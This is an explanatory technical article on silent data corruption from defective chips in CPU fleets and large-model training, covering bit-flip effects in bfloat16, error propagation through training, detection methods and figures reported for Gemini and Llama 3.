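# Silent data corruption in large-scale AI training, and what it shows about bit-flip attacks

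## How a chip can miscompute without an error, and how the error reaches the model

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result, such as an incorrect product of two numbers, that computer hardware produces without any error signal, so software uses it as if it were right. The idea is old in fault-tolerant computing, but the concerns in the early 2010s were radiation, unsteady supply voltage and circuit ageing, according to Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. Few engineers then considered chips that left the factory with a defect a serious source of errors. That changed once companies with very large data centres investigated. Facebook began its investigation in 2018, and its report *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) described processors that made repeatable mistakes far more often than radiation models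 predicted.

Training large language models is unusually exposed to such mistakes. It adjusts a model's weights, a very long list of numbers, a little at a time on thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips built for matrix arithmetic). The chips run for weeks or months and exchange results at every step. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one silent data corruption (SDC) event every week or two for its Gemini models.

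A hardware fault can also cause a crash or a detected error. In a crash, the program stops, for example because of an illegal instruction. In a detected error, a hardware or software check finds the damage and halts the job before the damage spreads. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates SDC from both because both alert engineers at once to a problem. This distinction holds only at the moment of the fault, since a silent error can still cause a crash later. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, a corrupted operation once left two arrays with mismatched sizes. The job stopped several lines later, in correct code, and the error message led developers to look for a software bug.

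The errors can be very large. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The right answer was −8.58 × 10^20, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

### Faults and their physical causes

A transient fault is a one-off error on otherwise healthy hardware. For example, a particle strike can deposit enough charge in a circuit to flip a bit, changing it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The next time the chip does the same calculation, the answer is right. Such events are comparatively rare at ground level. Meta (2025) puts them at about one fault per million devices, compared with roughly one per thousand for silent corruption.

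A permanent fault is a lasting defect in a chip. In the simplest case a point in the circuit sticks at 0 or at 1 whatever the input. An intermittent fault is a permanent defect that shows only for some inputs or operating conditions, and it is the kind that does most to confuse people who train models. Lei and colleagues traced every incident they caught to a defect that recurred on the same GPU, yet none of these GPUs failed every time it ran the same program. (Usage varies. Meta's engineers file faults under "transient" when they are hard to reproduce, which takes in many that are intermittent in the sense used here.)

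Timing explains much of this on-and-off behaviour. A chip works to a clock, and at each tick it records whatever signals have arrived. Designers leave a margin so that even the slowest path through the circuit settles in time. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a partly degraded transistor or wire adds a small delay that reduces this margin, so that at certain voltages or clock speeds the chip records a signal before it has settled. Whether this happens also depends on the data. In the simplest kind of adder, adding 1 to binary 0100 changes one digit, while adding 1 to 0111 sends a carry through several digits in turn. A chip with a slow carry path can do the first sum correctly every time and still fail on the second.

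Factory tests miss some of these defects. Mitra and colleagues explain that manufacturers consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes, while a thorough test with realistic workloads can take hours. Other defects are dormant when the chip ships and become active after weeks or months of use. Wear also creates new defects, for example through electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal in a wire.

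Researchers partly disagree about how much ageing is to blame. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues saw many GPUs develop SDC only around a year after deployment. They attribute this to cumulative degradation, in which heavy computation slowly shifts the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues, writing from Google, also see chips go bad in the field, but much earlier than their expected lifetime, and they do not think end-of-life ageing is the cause. Both groups may well be describing similar chips that were weak from the start and got worse under load. Either way, a chip that passed every test on delivery can start to miscompute during a training run.

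### Why error-correcting memory does not catch them

A standard defence against flipped bits in data-centre chips is an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to let memory detect and repair small errors. The common version corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two, but three or more can escape it, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

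The larger gap is that ECC does not check arithmetic. Memory computes the extra bits when it writes a word and compares them when it reads the word back. If a multiplier delivers a wrong product, the memory computes valid extra bits for that product, and every later read passes. Zheng and colleagues found that the number of ECC errors on their defective GPUs was unrelated to the silent errors, and that clock speeds and temperatures looked normal.

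One way to check arithmetic is the residue check, which compares remainders. When dividing by 3, the factors in 7 × 8 = 56 leave remainders 1 and 2, whose product is 2, and 56 also leaves 2. A faulty answer of 57 leaves 0 and fails the check, but 59 leaves 2 and passes. Mitra and colleagues list residue and parity errors in arithmetic units among the signals that expose defective chips in Google's fleet, so some units have this protection. Duplicating whole circuits would catch far more errors, but they consider the extra chip area, energy and time too much for ordinary hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, recommends that chip makers add something in between, such as checksums (short summaries of a result, computed in two ways so that a mismatch reveals an error).

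### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much harm a flipped bit does depends on its place in the number. Most large models train in bfloat16, a format that stores a number in 16 bits: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa. If E is the exponent field read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and M the mantissa field read as a whole number from 0 to 127, then the size of an ordinary value is

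2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

As in scientific notation, the exponent sets a number's scale and the mantissa gives its significant digits. With the exponent bits numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit j from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to E, which multiplies the value by 2^(2^j). The reverse flip divides the value by the same factor. The factor is 2 for bit 0, 256 for bit 3, and 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, for bit 7.

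The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and M is 0. Flipping a single bit turns 0.5 into one of the following values.

| Bit flipped | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Exponent bit 7 (top) | 0 to 1 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Exponent bit 6 | 1 to 0 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Exponent bit 3 | 1 to 0 | about 0.002 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
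| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | about 0.504 |

The rule does not hold at the ends of the range. An exponent field of all ones stands for infinity or for NaN ("not a number", the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result), so flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN. The format reserves an exponent field of all zeros for zero and for extremely small numbers.

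Any value smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit always makes the value vastly larger. Nearly all of a language model's weights and gradients are in this range. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to the other exponent bits. Gradients tend to be tiny, and tiny numbers have low exponent codes, which contain more zeros. A random exponent flip is therefore more likely to enlarge a gradient than to enlarge a bigger number. Enlarged gradients are the harmful ones, since a gradient that shrinks to nothing only fails to contribute to the update.

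To test how much the position of a flipped bit matters, Altenbernd and colleagues trained a small model of 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps on one GPU. In about one step out of ten, they flipped a chosen bit in the inputs of some of its matrix multiplications. Sign and mantissa flips had no measurable effect on the final loss (the number that training tries to reduce). Flips of the three lowest exponent bits, which change a value by a factor of 16 at most, had no measurable effect either. Flips of exponent bits 3 and 4, which change a value by factors of 256 and 65,536, raised the loss. Flips of any higher exponent bit ended in NaN. The error rate was far higher than in real clusters, so the results can be used to rank the bits by their effect on training, but not to predict how often training fails.

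A bit flip that does not show up in the loss can still change a model's behavior. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines memory corruption in models that are already answering users. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the output remained coherent, so a text-quality filter would let it through.

These thresholds differ in other formats. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and flipping one bit multiplies a value by at most 65,536 if the result stays finite. Real defects are also more complicated than a single flipped bit. When Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the circuit design of an NVIDIA H100, a fault in a matrix unit corrupted small square patches of the output, and a fault in cache memory corrupted an entire row.

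### One wrong number through a training step

Suppose that a chip gets one number wrong during the forward pass, in which a batch of text runs through the model's layers to produce predictions. The next matrix multiplication uses that number in every element of one row of its output, so one wrong value becomes thousands. Later steps often shrink these errors. Most models rescale values between layers by dividing each vector by its typical magnitude, for example with RMS normalization. If one entry in a vector of 4,096 is enormous, this step reduces it to 64 and pushes all the others towards zero, so the vector loses its useful content. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to one, also limits size, but it can give the whole share to the wrong word. Residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, pass on an oversized value without shrinking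 it. Studies that inject errors on purpose differ on how much lasting harm results, and the harm varies with the computation that goes wrong.

The error next reaches the loss, which dilutes it by averaging over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the batch. If the error makes the model badly wrong about a single token and adds 20 to that token's loss, the average over a batch of 500,000 tokens rises by 0.00004, which is too small to see on a chart. A NaN isn't diluted, because any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. Meta describes how a NaN produced in a few computations on a single accelerator goes on to affect the host machine and finally the whole cluster.

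In the backward pass, the chip computes gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer. The first computes the gradients for the layer's own weights, and an error in it stays in that layer. The second computes the gradient that is passed back to the previous layer, so an error in it reaches the weights of every earlier layer. Because gradients are small, a flipped exponent bit is most likely to enlarge a number during this pass. Later computations in the same step don't replace the bad values, even if they run correctly.

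Up to this point the damage is confined to one data-parallel group, a set of chips that hold one copy of the model and process their own share of each batch. The groups then average their gradients, which divides an error in one group's gradient by the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, an error of 0.5 becomes a harmless 0.0005, but an error of 10^38 becomes 10^35, which is still large enough to do harm. Tyagi and colleagues give this dilution as one reason why faults in weight gradients did little harm in their experiments. They say that faults in forward results and in the gradients passed between layers, by contrast, propagate without attenuation. That is true within the faulty group, but those errors also end up in weight gradients, contaminating many more of them, and are then averaged across groups in the same way.

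After averaging, every group receives the same slightly wrong gradient and makes the same slightly wrong update, so all copies of the model still match. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that comparing checksums of the weights between copies, a recommended safeguard, does not address this kind of error, because it has already reached every copy.

Most training runs then clip the gradient. They compute its overall length, the norm, and if this exceeds a threshold they scale the whole gradient down to the threshold:

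clipped gradient = gradient × (threshold / norm)

Gradient clipping limits how far one bad step can move the model, but it scales every element of the gradient by the same factor. For example, a gradient of four elements, all 0.5, has a norm of exactly 1, so a clipping threshold of 1 leaves it unchanged. If a fault replaces the last element with 1,000, the norm rises to about 1,000, and clipping divides every element by that norm. The three correct elements drop to about 0.0005 each and the corrupted one to almost exactly 1, so the step has the permitted length but points almost entirely along the corrupted element.

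Larger errors break the procedure. To get the norm, the computer squares every element, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10^19 overflows to infinity. The threshold divided by infinity is zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this happen: the clipped gradient collapsed to zero and the model learned nothing from that batch. They used a single GPU, but they reason that in a large run one faulty chip could in this way throw out the work of thousands for that step. (If a gradient element is itself infinite, the result is worse, since infinity times zero is NaN.)

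The optimizer turns the gradient that remains after clipping into a change in the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. With the common settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, each new gradient counts for a tenth of m and a thousandth of v. A gradient G that is far larger than all earlier ones therefore adds 0.1 G to m and makes √v about 0.032 G. The weight moves by roughly 3.2 learning rates however large G is, compared with about one or less in an ordinary step. Because m takes many steps to fade, the weight moves about 32 learning rates in the wrong direction in total. After that, v is still large enough to shrink later steps. In a model with a billion weights and a gradient norm of 1, a typical gradient element is about 0.00003, and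 a corrupted element that clipping has left near 1 would hold its weight almost still for thousands of steps.

The optimizer therefore limits the immediate damage, but the error remains in its running averages. Without clipping, the effect can be permanent. If v overflows to infinity, it stays infinite because multiplying it by 0.999 at each step doesn't reduce it, and the weight then changes only through a small routine decay. In one of Altenbernd and colleagues' runs without clipping, training stopped making progress.

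Even when an error causes no dramatic failure, it leaves the weights slightly different from those of an otherwise identical fault-free run. The next batch then produces slightly different gradients, which lead to slightly different weights, and the gap between the two runs grows. This growing gap is called weight drift. Ma and colleagues trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for SDC, and found weight drift even though the gradient errors were small compared with the gradient itself. The drift had little effect on the pretraining loss.

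A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which training can resume. If an error has corrupted either, the checkpoint includes the corrupted values. Going back to a checkpoint is the normal remedy for a loss spike (a sudden jump in the training loss), and it works if the checkpoint is older than the fault. A later checkpoint restores the corrupted values. If the defective chip is still in the cluster, it can corrupt the run again even after a restart from a clean checkpoint. ByteDance's engineers restarted one run repeatedly from the same checkpoint and saw the loss spike in some attempts, at different steps, but not in others.

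### Chosen bits

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes chosen bits of a model in memory to damage or alter its behaviour. The best-known method, Rowhammer, works by accessing one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. The attacker typically targets the stored weights of a finished model and can look for the few bits that most affect its behaviour.

A defective chip corrupts whatever computation runs on the bad circuit, and the resulting errors must survive averaging, clipping and thousands of later updates to affect the finished model. An attacker who changes a finished model avoids those steps, although ECC, which can't detect bad arithmetic, does make it harder to alter memory. Both kinds of fault affect the same number formats and layers, and flipping an exponent bit is equally dangerous whether it is deliberate or accidental. Companies and universities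 now have considerable evidence about accidental faults, which raises the question of what they reveal about a model's sensitivity to deliberate ones.

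## Defective processors in the fleets of Meta, Google and Alibaba

The first large body of evidence on defective chips came from CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run databases and web services. Google's engineers became aware of the problem in 2016 or 2017, according to Mitra and colleagues, and Meta, then called Facebook, dates its first signs of the problem to 2016. Both companies described their findings publicly in 2021. In 2023, Alibaba reported how many defective processors it had found among more than a million.

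### Wrong answers from machines that looked healthy

The case in Facebook's 2021 report began with missing files. A data-processing job that decompressed stored files used a power function to calculate each file's size before writing it out. On one machine, the function sometimes returned 0 for files that weren't empty. The job then skipped those files, which later caused applications that needed them to fail.

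*Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary that quotes the report at length, describes the search for the cause. Extra logging on every machine led the engineers to a single host, whose own logs showed nothing wrong. The failures looked random when the job ran on many threads at once. When the engineers ran it on one thread, they found that core 59, one of the processor's independent computing units, always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which is 156, but gave the correct 142 for 1.1^52. They then cut the code that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines to 60 lines of assembly, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions.

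At Google, a large data-analysis pipeline started to give wrong answers after engineers changed a low-level software library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some rare instructions more often, and defective cores in a few machines executed those instructions incorrectly. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) calls such cores "mercurial". One of them made an error in AES, a standard encryption method, that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data. Any other core that decrypted the data got gibberish. The faulty core would have passed a self-test that encrypted data, decrypted it and compared the result with the original.

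Alibaba's engineers spent weeks investigating why a storage application kept reporting mismatches between users' data and its checksum. The cause was one processor whose checksum instruction sometimes gave the wrong result. In a second case, the processor calculated checksums correctly but failed to keep its cores' copies of shared memory consistent. When one thread wrote data and its checksum, another thread sometimes read a mismatched pair.

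These incidents led to a systematic search. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested over one million CPUs in 28 data centres over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer. They found 3.61 faulty processors per ten thousand, and the manufacturer confirmed the faulty processors described in the paper. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per ten thousand across chip designs and was no lower in newer designs than in older ones.

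### Why a defect shows only sometimes

A defect affects only the programs that use the defective part. In about half of Alibaba's faulty processors, only one core was defective, probably because the flaw was in a part that cores don't share, such as the arithmetic unit. On two processors, the suspected cause was a single instruction that calculates an arctangent, because every test that used it could reproduce the error and every other test passed.

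Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors in depth and traced the silent errors to five functions: ordinary arithmetic and logic, floating-point arithmetic, vector operations (which process several numbers at once), and two mechanisms that keep shared memory consistent. These circuits don't necessarily break most often, because a defect in circuitry that the operating system uses constantly would probably crash the machine rather than cause a silent error.

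Whether a defective processor makes an error also depends on the numbers in the calculation, and nobody can test every case, since two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 different pairs. A processor that passes a test can still fail later. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a device at Meta that ran the same sequence of computations every day and began to fail after six months.

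Temperature explains some of the strangest behaviour. On one Alibaba processor, one test failed only above 59°C, which was within the permitted range but well above the idle temperature of about 45°C. Several days of testing below 59°C produced no errors. In six of the 27 processors, the error rate grew roughly exponentially with temperature. Heat also explained why one core failed only when its neighbours were busy, because the cores shared a cooler, and why one test failed only if a more demanding test had just heated the chip.

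Researchers disagree about what else triggers an error. Wang and colleagues found that failing tests used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than passing ones, and concluded that heavy use itself triggers errors. To separate the effect of use from that of heat, they varied the load on the faulty processor while keeping the temperature almost constant, and errors still rose with load.

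*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the best predictor of whether an instruction would produce an error was the sequence of instructions around it. How often the instruction ran and what inputs it received were poor predictors. The researchers used a tool that makes a program execute instructions twice and compare the results. They ran such programs on more than 3,000 Google servers already suspected or known to be faulty, and detected 100 defective ones. Only one of the servers failed on a test made of a single instruction.

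Google's sample is almost four times as large as Alibaba's and covers a wider range of programs, which favours Google's explanation. Facebook's engineers also needed 60 lines of assembly to reproduce their fault. But running an instruction twice and comparing the results can't reveal a core that gives the same wrong answer both times, as core 59 did with 1.1^53. The method may therefore find a larger share of the defects that depend on context than of those that don't.

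Wang and colleagues also found that bit flips in floating-point results were mostly in the mantissa, so the errors were small. Of the wrong 64-bit results, 99.9% were off by less than 0.02%, and about 80% of the wrong 32-bit results were off by less than 5%. On a given processor and test, the flips tended to recur at the same bit positions.

If accelerators failed in the same way, many silent errors would be too small to disturb training, but accelerator errors may be larger. The mantissa takes up 52 bits of a 64-bit floating-point number but only 7 of the 16 bits in bfloat16, so a bit flip in a bfloat16 number is less likely to land in the mantissa. And the faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues tested returned infinities and large numbers with the wrong sign.

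### Testing machines that have work to do

Meta built two testing routines for its fleet. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service for other reasons, such as repairs or firmware upgrades, once their work has moved elsewhere. Its tests can be long and disruptive, and average about a minute each. Ripple runs alongside live work, in bursts that average about 40 milliseconds. Meta's engineers had to rewrite tests to fit these bursts, and had to measure how much the testing slowed each kind of application.

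Dixit and colleagues compared the two routines on one family of CPU defects. Fleetscanner found 93% of the faults that either routine detected, and Ripple found 77%. Both routines found 70% of the faults, which took Ripple up to 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Fleetscanner alone found 23% because its tests run longer. The 7% that only Ripple found came from defects that appear when a processor switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work. These percentages exclude faults that both routines missed.

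Fleetscanner and Ripple used similar amounts of machine time per month. Fleetscanner had used about 4 billion seconds in roughly three years, or about 110 million a month, and Ripple used about 100 million a month. Ripple found the shared 70% in 15 days, using about 50 million seconds, while one six-month pass of Fleetscanner used more than 600 million. Ripple therefore needs less machine time to check the whole fleet for a newly discovered type of fault. Fleetscanner has since become faster, and by 2025 it covered the fleet every 45 to 60 days.

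Alibaba's routine gave every processor 10.55 hours of tests every three months, about 0.5% of its time. Much of this testing was wasted, because 560 of the 633 test programs never found an error in the part of the fleet with detailed records. Wang and colleagues designed a replacement, Farron, that favours tests that have found errors before, heats the processor while testing it, and briefly slows live work if the chip gets too hot. It cut a round of tests to about an hour and still found more of the known errors than the old routine. They measured this on faulty processors from the same fleet they had used to decide which tests to favour, so the gain may be smaller on an unfamiliar chip.

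A defect that silently corrupts data may also crash programs at other times, so companies can look for defective cores by tracking crashes, without running tests. Google suspects a core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with five or more crashes in at least three different functions within 30 days. Mitra and colleagues report that over 70% of the cores this rule picked out produced silent errors in later testing. Meta's version, Hardware Sentinel, looks for software exceptions that cluster on particular cores, and the company says it outperforms testing-based methods by 41%.

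### Meta's methods for AI hardware

Meta now also runs these tools on its AI servers. In 2025 Meta wrote that training corrects only a limited subset of such errors by itself, contrary to common belief. The company adds several methods for clusters used in training.

When a NaN stops a run, engineers repeat a few training steps on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster until they isolate the machine that produces it. If each round halves the number of suspect machines, ten rounds are enough to search 1,024. The engineers then replace the machine and resume from a checkpoint. The search fails if the fault doesn't recur while it is running, which can happen because the fault depends on data and temperature.

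Another check is to train a model with known results for a few steps, but this shows only that the hardware handles those particular values correctly. A more thorough method repeats randomly chosen training steps on spare machines and halts the run if the results differ. It can expose a corrupted gradient that looks normal and might otherwise go unnoticed for weeks or months, but it needs extra hardware, more data movement and substantial changes to the training software.

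Silent corruption affects more than one supplier's chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's. Three new kinds of failure appeared at scale: silent corruption and two kinds of memory fault. As Meta dealt with them, the rate of failed training runs fell to less than half its peak.

### One device in a thousand

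Writers on the subject often say that one device in a thousand produces silent errors. The figures behind this statement count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2021 report | Faulty CPUs among machines | Hundreds in hundreds of thousands |
| Hochschild and colleagues (Google) | Faulty cores among machines | A few per several thousand |
| Wang and colleagues (Alibaba) | CPUs that failed the manufacturer's tests | 361 per million |
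| Mitra and colleagues (Google) | Chips that produced silent errors | About 1,000 per million |

Facebook's figure of hundreds in hundreds of thousands gives only an order of magnitude, and could mean anything from about one in 4,500 to one in 220. By 2022, Dixit and colleagues were reporting a rate of one in a thousand "silicon devices", a term that covers far more than CPUs. Meta repeated that number in a 2025 post and linked it to the dense circuitry of accelerators, but did not say how many accelerators it had tested or how many were faulty.

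Google's later count is much firmer. Across 11 computing platforms, the rate of defective processors ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with a simple average of about 915. Mitra and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound because their tests miss some defects. One in a thousand is a fair round number for CPUs, though Alibaba's rate is only about a third as high.

The figure is the share of chips ever found to be faulty, which can be far higher than the share of faulty chips in service on a given day. Alibaba caught 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service, and its regular tests afterwards found only about one more faulty processor in every 29,000. At Google, testing just before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines on one widely used server platform. Google's count of defective machines includes some whose defects were not silent.

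There is less evidence about defect rates in accelerators than in CPUs. Mitra and colleagues say that silent errors are a challenge for every type of compute chip but don't give a separate defect rate for accelerators. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, gives the one-in-a-thousand figure for CPUs and says only that accelerators and GPUs have the problem too. Any count based on standard tests is also likely to be too low, since Zheng and colleagues found that such tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs.

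Google has, however, measured how often an accelerator makes mistakes once it is defective. Its engineers added checks to thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of the running time. The median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one about every 1,100 hours. For defective CPUs, which Google measured with test programs, the median was one about every 1,200 hours. (Alibaba's faulty processors often failed more than once a minute, but only on tests that engineers already knew would make them fail.)

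A defect rate of one in a thousand is therefore a reasonable guess for accelerators. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have ten defective ones, compared with three or four at Alibaba's average rate and about 19 at the rate of Google's worst platform. If each of the ten made errors at Google's median rate, the cluster would produce an error every four or five days. That is close to Google's estimate of one event every week or two for Gemini, but the result depends on the assumed cluster size.

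## What Google and Meta reported from training Gemini and Llama 3

The share of defective chips gives only a rough estimate of how often a training run will go wrong. Google and Meta have also published figures from training Gemini and Llama 3.

Google's Gemini Team reported first, estimating in *Gemini* (2023) that one SDC event occurred every week or two. The team had trained the largest of the first Gemini models on TPUv4 chips, Google's own accelerators, spread over several data centres. The chips come in groups of 4,096, but the team gave neither the number of groups nor a count of events, so outsiders can't turn the estimate into a rate per chip.

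*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports on 54 days of training Meta's model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
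|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| All other causes | 72 | 17.2% |

(Meta's own table gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35.3% of 419.)

Six events in 54 days is one every nine days, which is within Google's range. The agreement doesn't mean much, because the two companies used different chips and probably different numbers of them. If all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout, Meta had one SDC interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and one interruption of any kind per 46,000 GPU-hours.

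The second figure has hardly changed since. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, report about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions for Muse Wonder, which Meta trained on newer NVIDIA chips. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure to more than 54,000. But clusters have grown, and at 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. The paper doesn't break the interruptions down by cause, but if SDC still caused 1.4% of them, that cluster would have an SDC interruption about every day and a half.

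None of this did obvious harm to Llama 3. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, so automated systems must have handled at least three of the six caused by SDC. Meta saw few loss spikes and never had to correct a diverging run. That rules out large, lasting damage to the loss, but small errors could still have affected the weights.

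### Finding the faulty machine

*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023), from the start-up Adept, is the most detailed early account of such a search. It describes a training run that produced a NaN. When Adept restarted the run from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, the loss followed the same curve, but the NaN appeared at a different step.

This was suspicious, but it didn't prove that a chip was faulty, because healthy chips can also give slightly different answers from one run to the next. Accelerators add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. The order can affect the result because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

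The engineers therefore made the training deterministic, so that healthy hardware would produce the same bits every time, although this can slow training considerably. Repeated runs now matched exactly until a NaN appeared, again at a different step each time. Then one run first differed from the others by a slightly different loss instead of a NaN. The difference was too small to notice on an ordinary chart, and the ECC counters showed nothing unusual.

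They looked for the machine responsible by running the same deterministic job separately on every machine and comparing the results. Within 1,000 seconds, one machine's results differed from the others. They replaced it, and the next run continued for weeks without a NaN. A simpler test that only multiplied matrices sometimes missed faults that the training job exposed, because training also moves data between chips, memories and machines.

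In Adept's later experience, a machine that was going to fail this test usually did so within 1,000 seconds and almost never after 10,000, or just under three hours. Google, however, found that the median defective accelerator makes one error about every 1,100 hours, which gives it roughly a 1 in 400 chance of failing in 10,000 seconds. Adept was looking for machines bad enough to break a run, and those fail quickly. A 10,000-second test is useful for finding them but would miss most of Google's defective chips.

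Google used similar methods for the first Gemini models. Its training system was fully deterministic, and engineers replayed computations to isolate incorrect ones. They also scanned idle machines for SDC and kept spare chips on standby. The spares need scanning too, since a defective one would reintroduce the corruption.

Recovery is harder after a silent error than after a crash. Google kept several copies of the model's state in memory and restored the run from an intact copy when a machine failed. With this approach, the share of time spent on useful training in its largest job rose from 85% to 97%. But a silent error may already be in every copy, and going back to an older checkpoint requires some idea of when the errors began.

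### What a comparison between machines can catch

Adept also wanted to catch errors during a run. Every machine held a full copy of the weights and optimizer state, and the machines periodically compared checksums of their copies. This added little overhead because the machines exchanged only a few bytes.

The engineers expected one machine's checksum to differ from all the others, and sometimes it did. On one occasion, however, a third of the machines had one checksum and two-thirds had another, and nothing showed which was correct. Either group was too large to have produced the same error independently.

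The way the machines add up their gradients explains this. They form a ring and split the gradient into pieces. In the first stage, each machine passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on, until every piece is complete on one machine. In the second stage, the finished pieces travel round the ring again, and each machine copies them. If a piece is damaged during this copying, every later machine receives the damaged version, while the earlier ones have the correct one.

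| Where the error occurs | Which machines end up wrong | Do checksums differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gradients on one machine | All, in the same way | No |
| Adding the gradients together | All, in the same way | No |
| Copying the finished sum round the ring | Those after the fault | Yes |
| Updating weights and optimizer state | The faulty machine | Yes |

The first two rows are the troublesome ones, because computing gradients is most of the work in training. Only repeating the computation can reveal an error there. Some training software already repeats the forward pass to save memory, and Elsen and colleagues suggest comparing the two results. But they add that developers are giving up the repeated pass because it slows training.

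They hope that a machine that makes undetectable errors will eventually make a detectable one too. That seems right for some defects, such as a bad connection that corrupts data in both stages of the ring. It is less convincing for a defect in the circuits that multiply matrices. AdamW updates each weight separately, without matrix multiplication, so such a defect could corrupt gradients for weeks without causing an error in the update computation.

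The comparison also requires at least two machines to hold copies of the same values. To save memory, many large runs split the weights and optimizer state across machines, so no two hold the same part. Elsen and colleagues note that their check then can't detect an error in the update. Meta split the optimizer state this way for Llama 3, so a wrong update on one GPU would probably have reached the others as if it were correct.

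### Replaying suspicious steps in Gemini 2.5

By the time Google trained its next generations of models, it had a way to repeat only some of the computations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also by the Gemini Team, covers training on several groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips in multiple data centres. In earlier large runs, finding a machine with SDC could take many hours. Engineers had to pause the run while they searched, then redo many steps that might be corrupt.

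In the new method, the software monitors a set of metrics at each step. The team doesn't list them, but the loss and the gradient norm are likely candidates, since training software computes both anyway. If any metric looks suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step by deterministic replay.

Suppose the gradient norm jumps to 50 times its usual value. The replay starts from the same weights and the same batch, so healthy chips must return the same bits. If the norm is identical, the likely cause is an unusual batch or an instability in the model. If it differs, a chip computed something incorrectly in one of the two runs.

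The system then finds that chip among thousands by comparing checksums of each device's intermediate results across the two attempts. Early in the step, only the faulty chip's results differ. By the end, its error has changed the numbers on many other chips, because they exchange data throughout the step. Within a few minutes, Google could identify a chip that had started to make intermittent errors and remove it from the job. The team found the method fairly simple to build, because a single program directs all the accelerators and has access to the state of the whole run.

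The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays confirmed hardware corruption. The rest were false alarms, which took little compute to check. The system therefore confirmed corruption in about 0.015% of steps, or one in 6,700.

Converting that rate to days requires the length of a step, which Google hasn't published. A Llama 3 step took about six seconds, judging by its batch size and computing speed. If Gemini's steps took as long, Google would have confirmed corruption about every 11 hours. Each step would have to last between 90 and 180 seconds to match the earlier estimate of one event every week or two.

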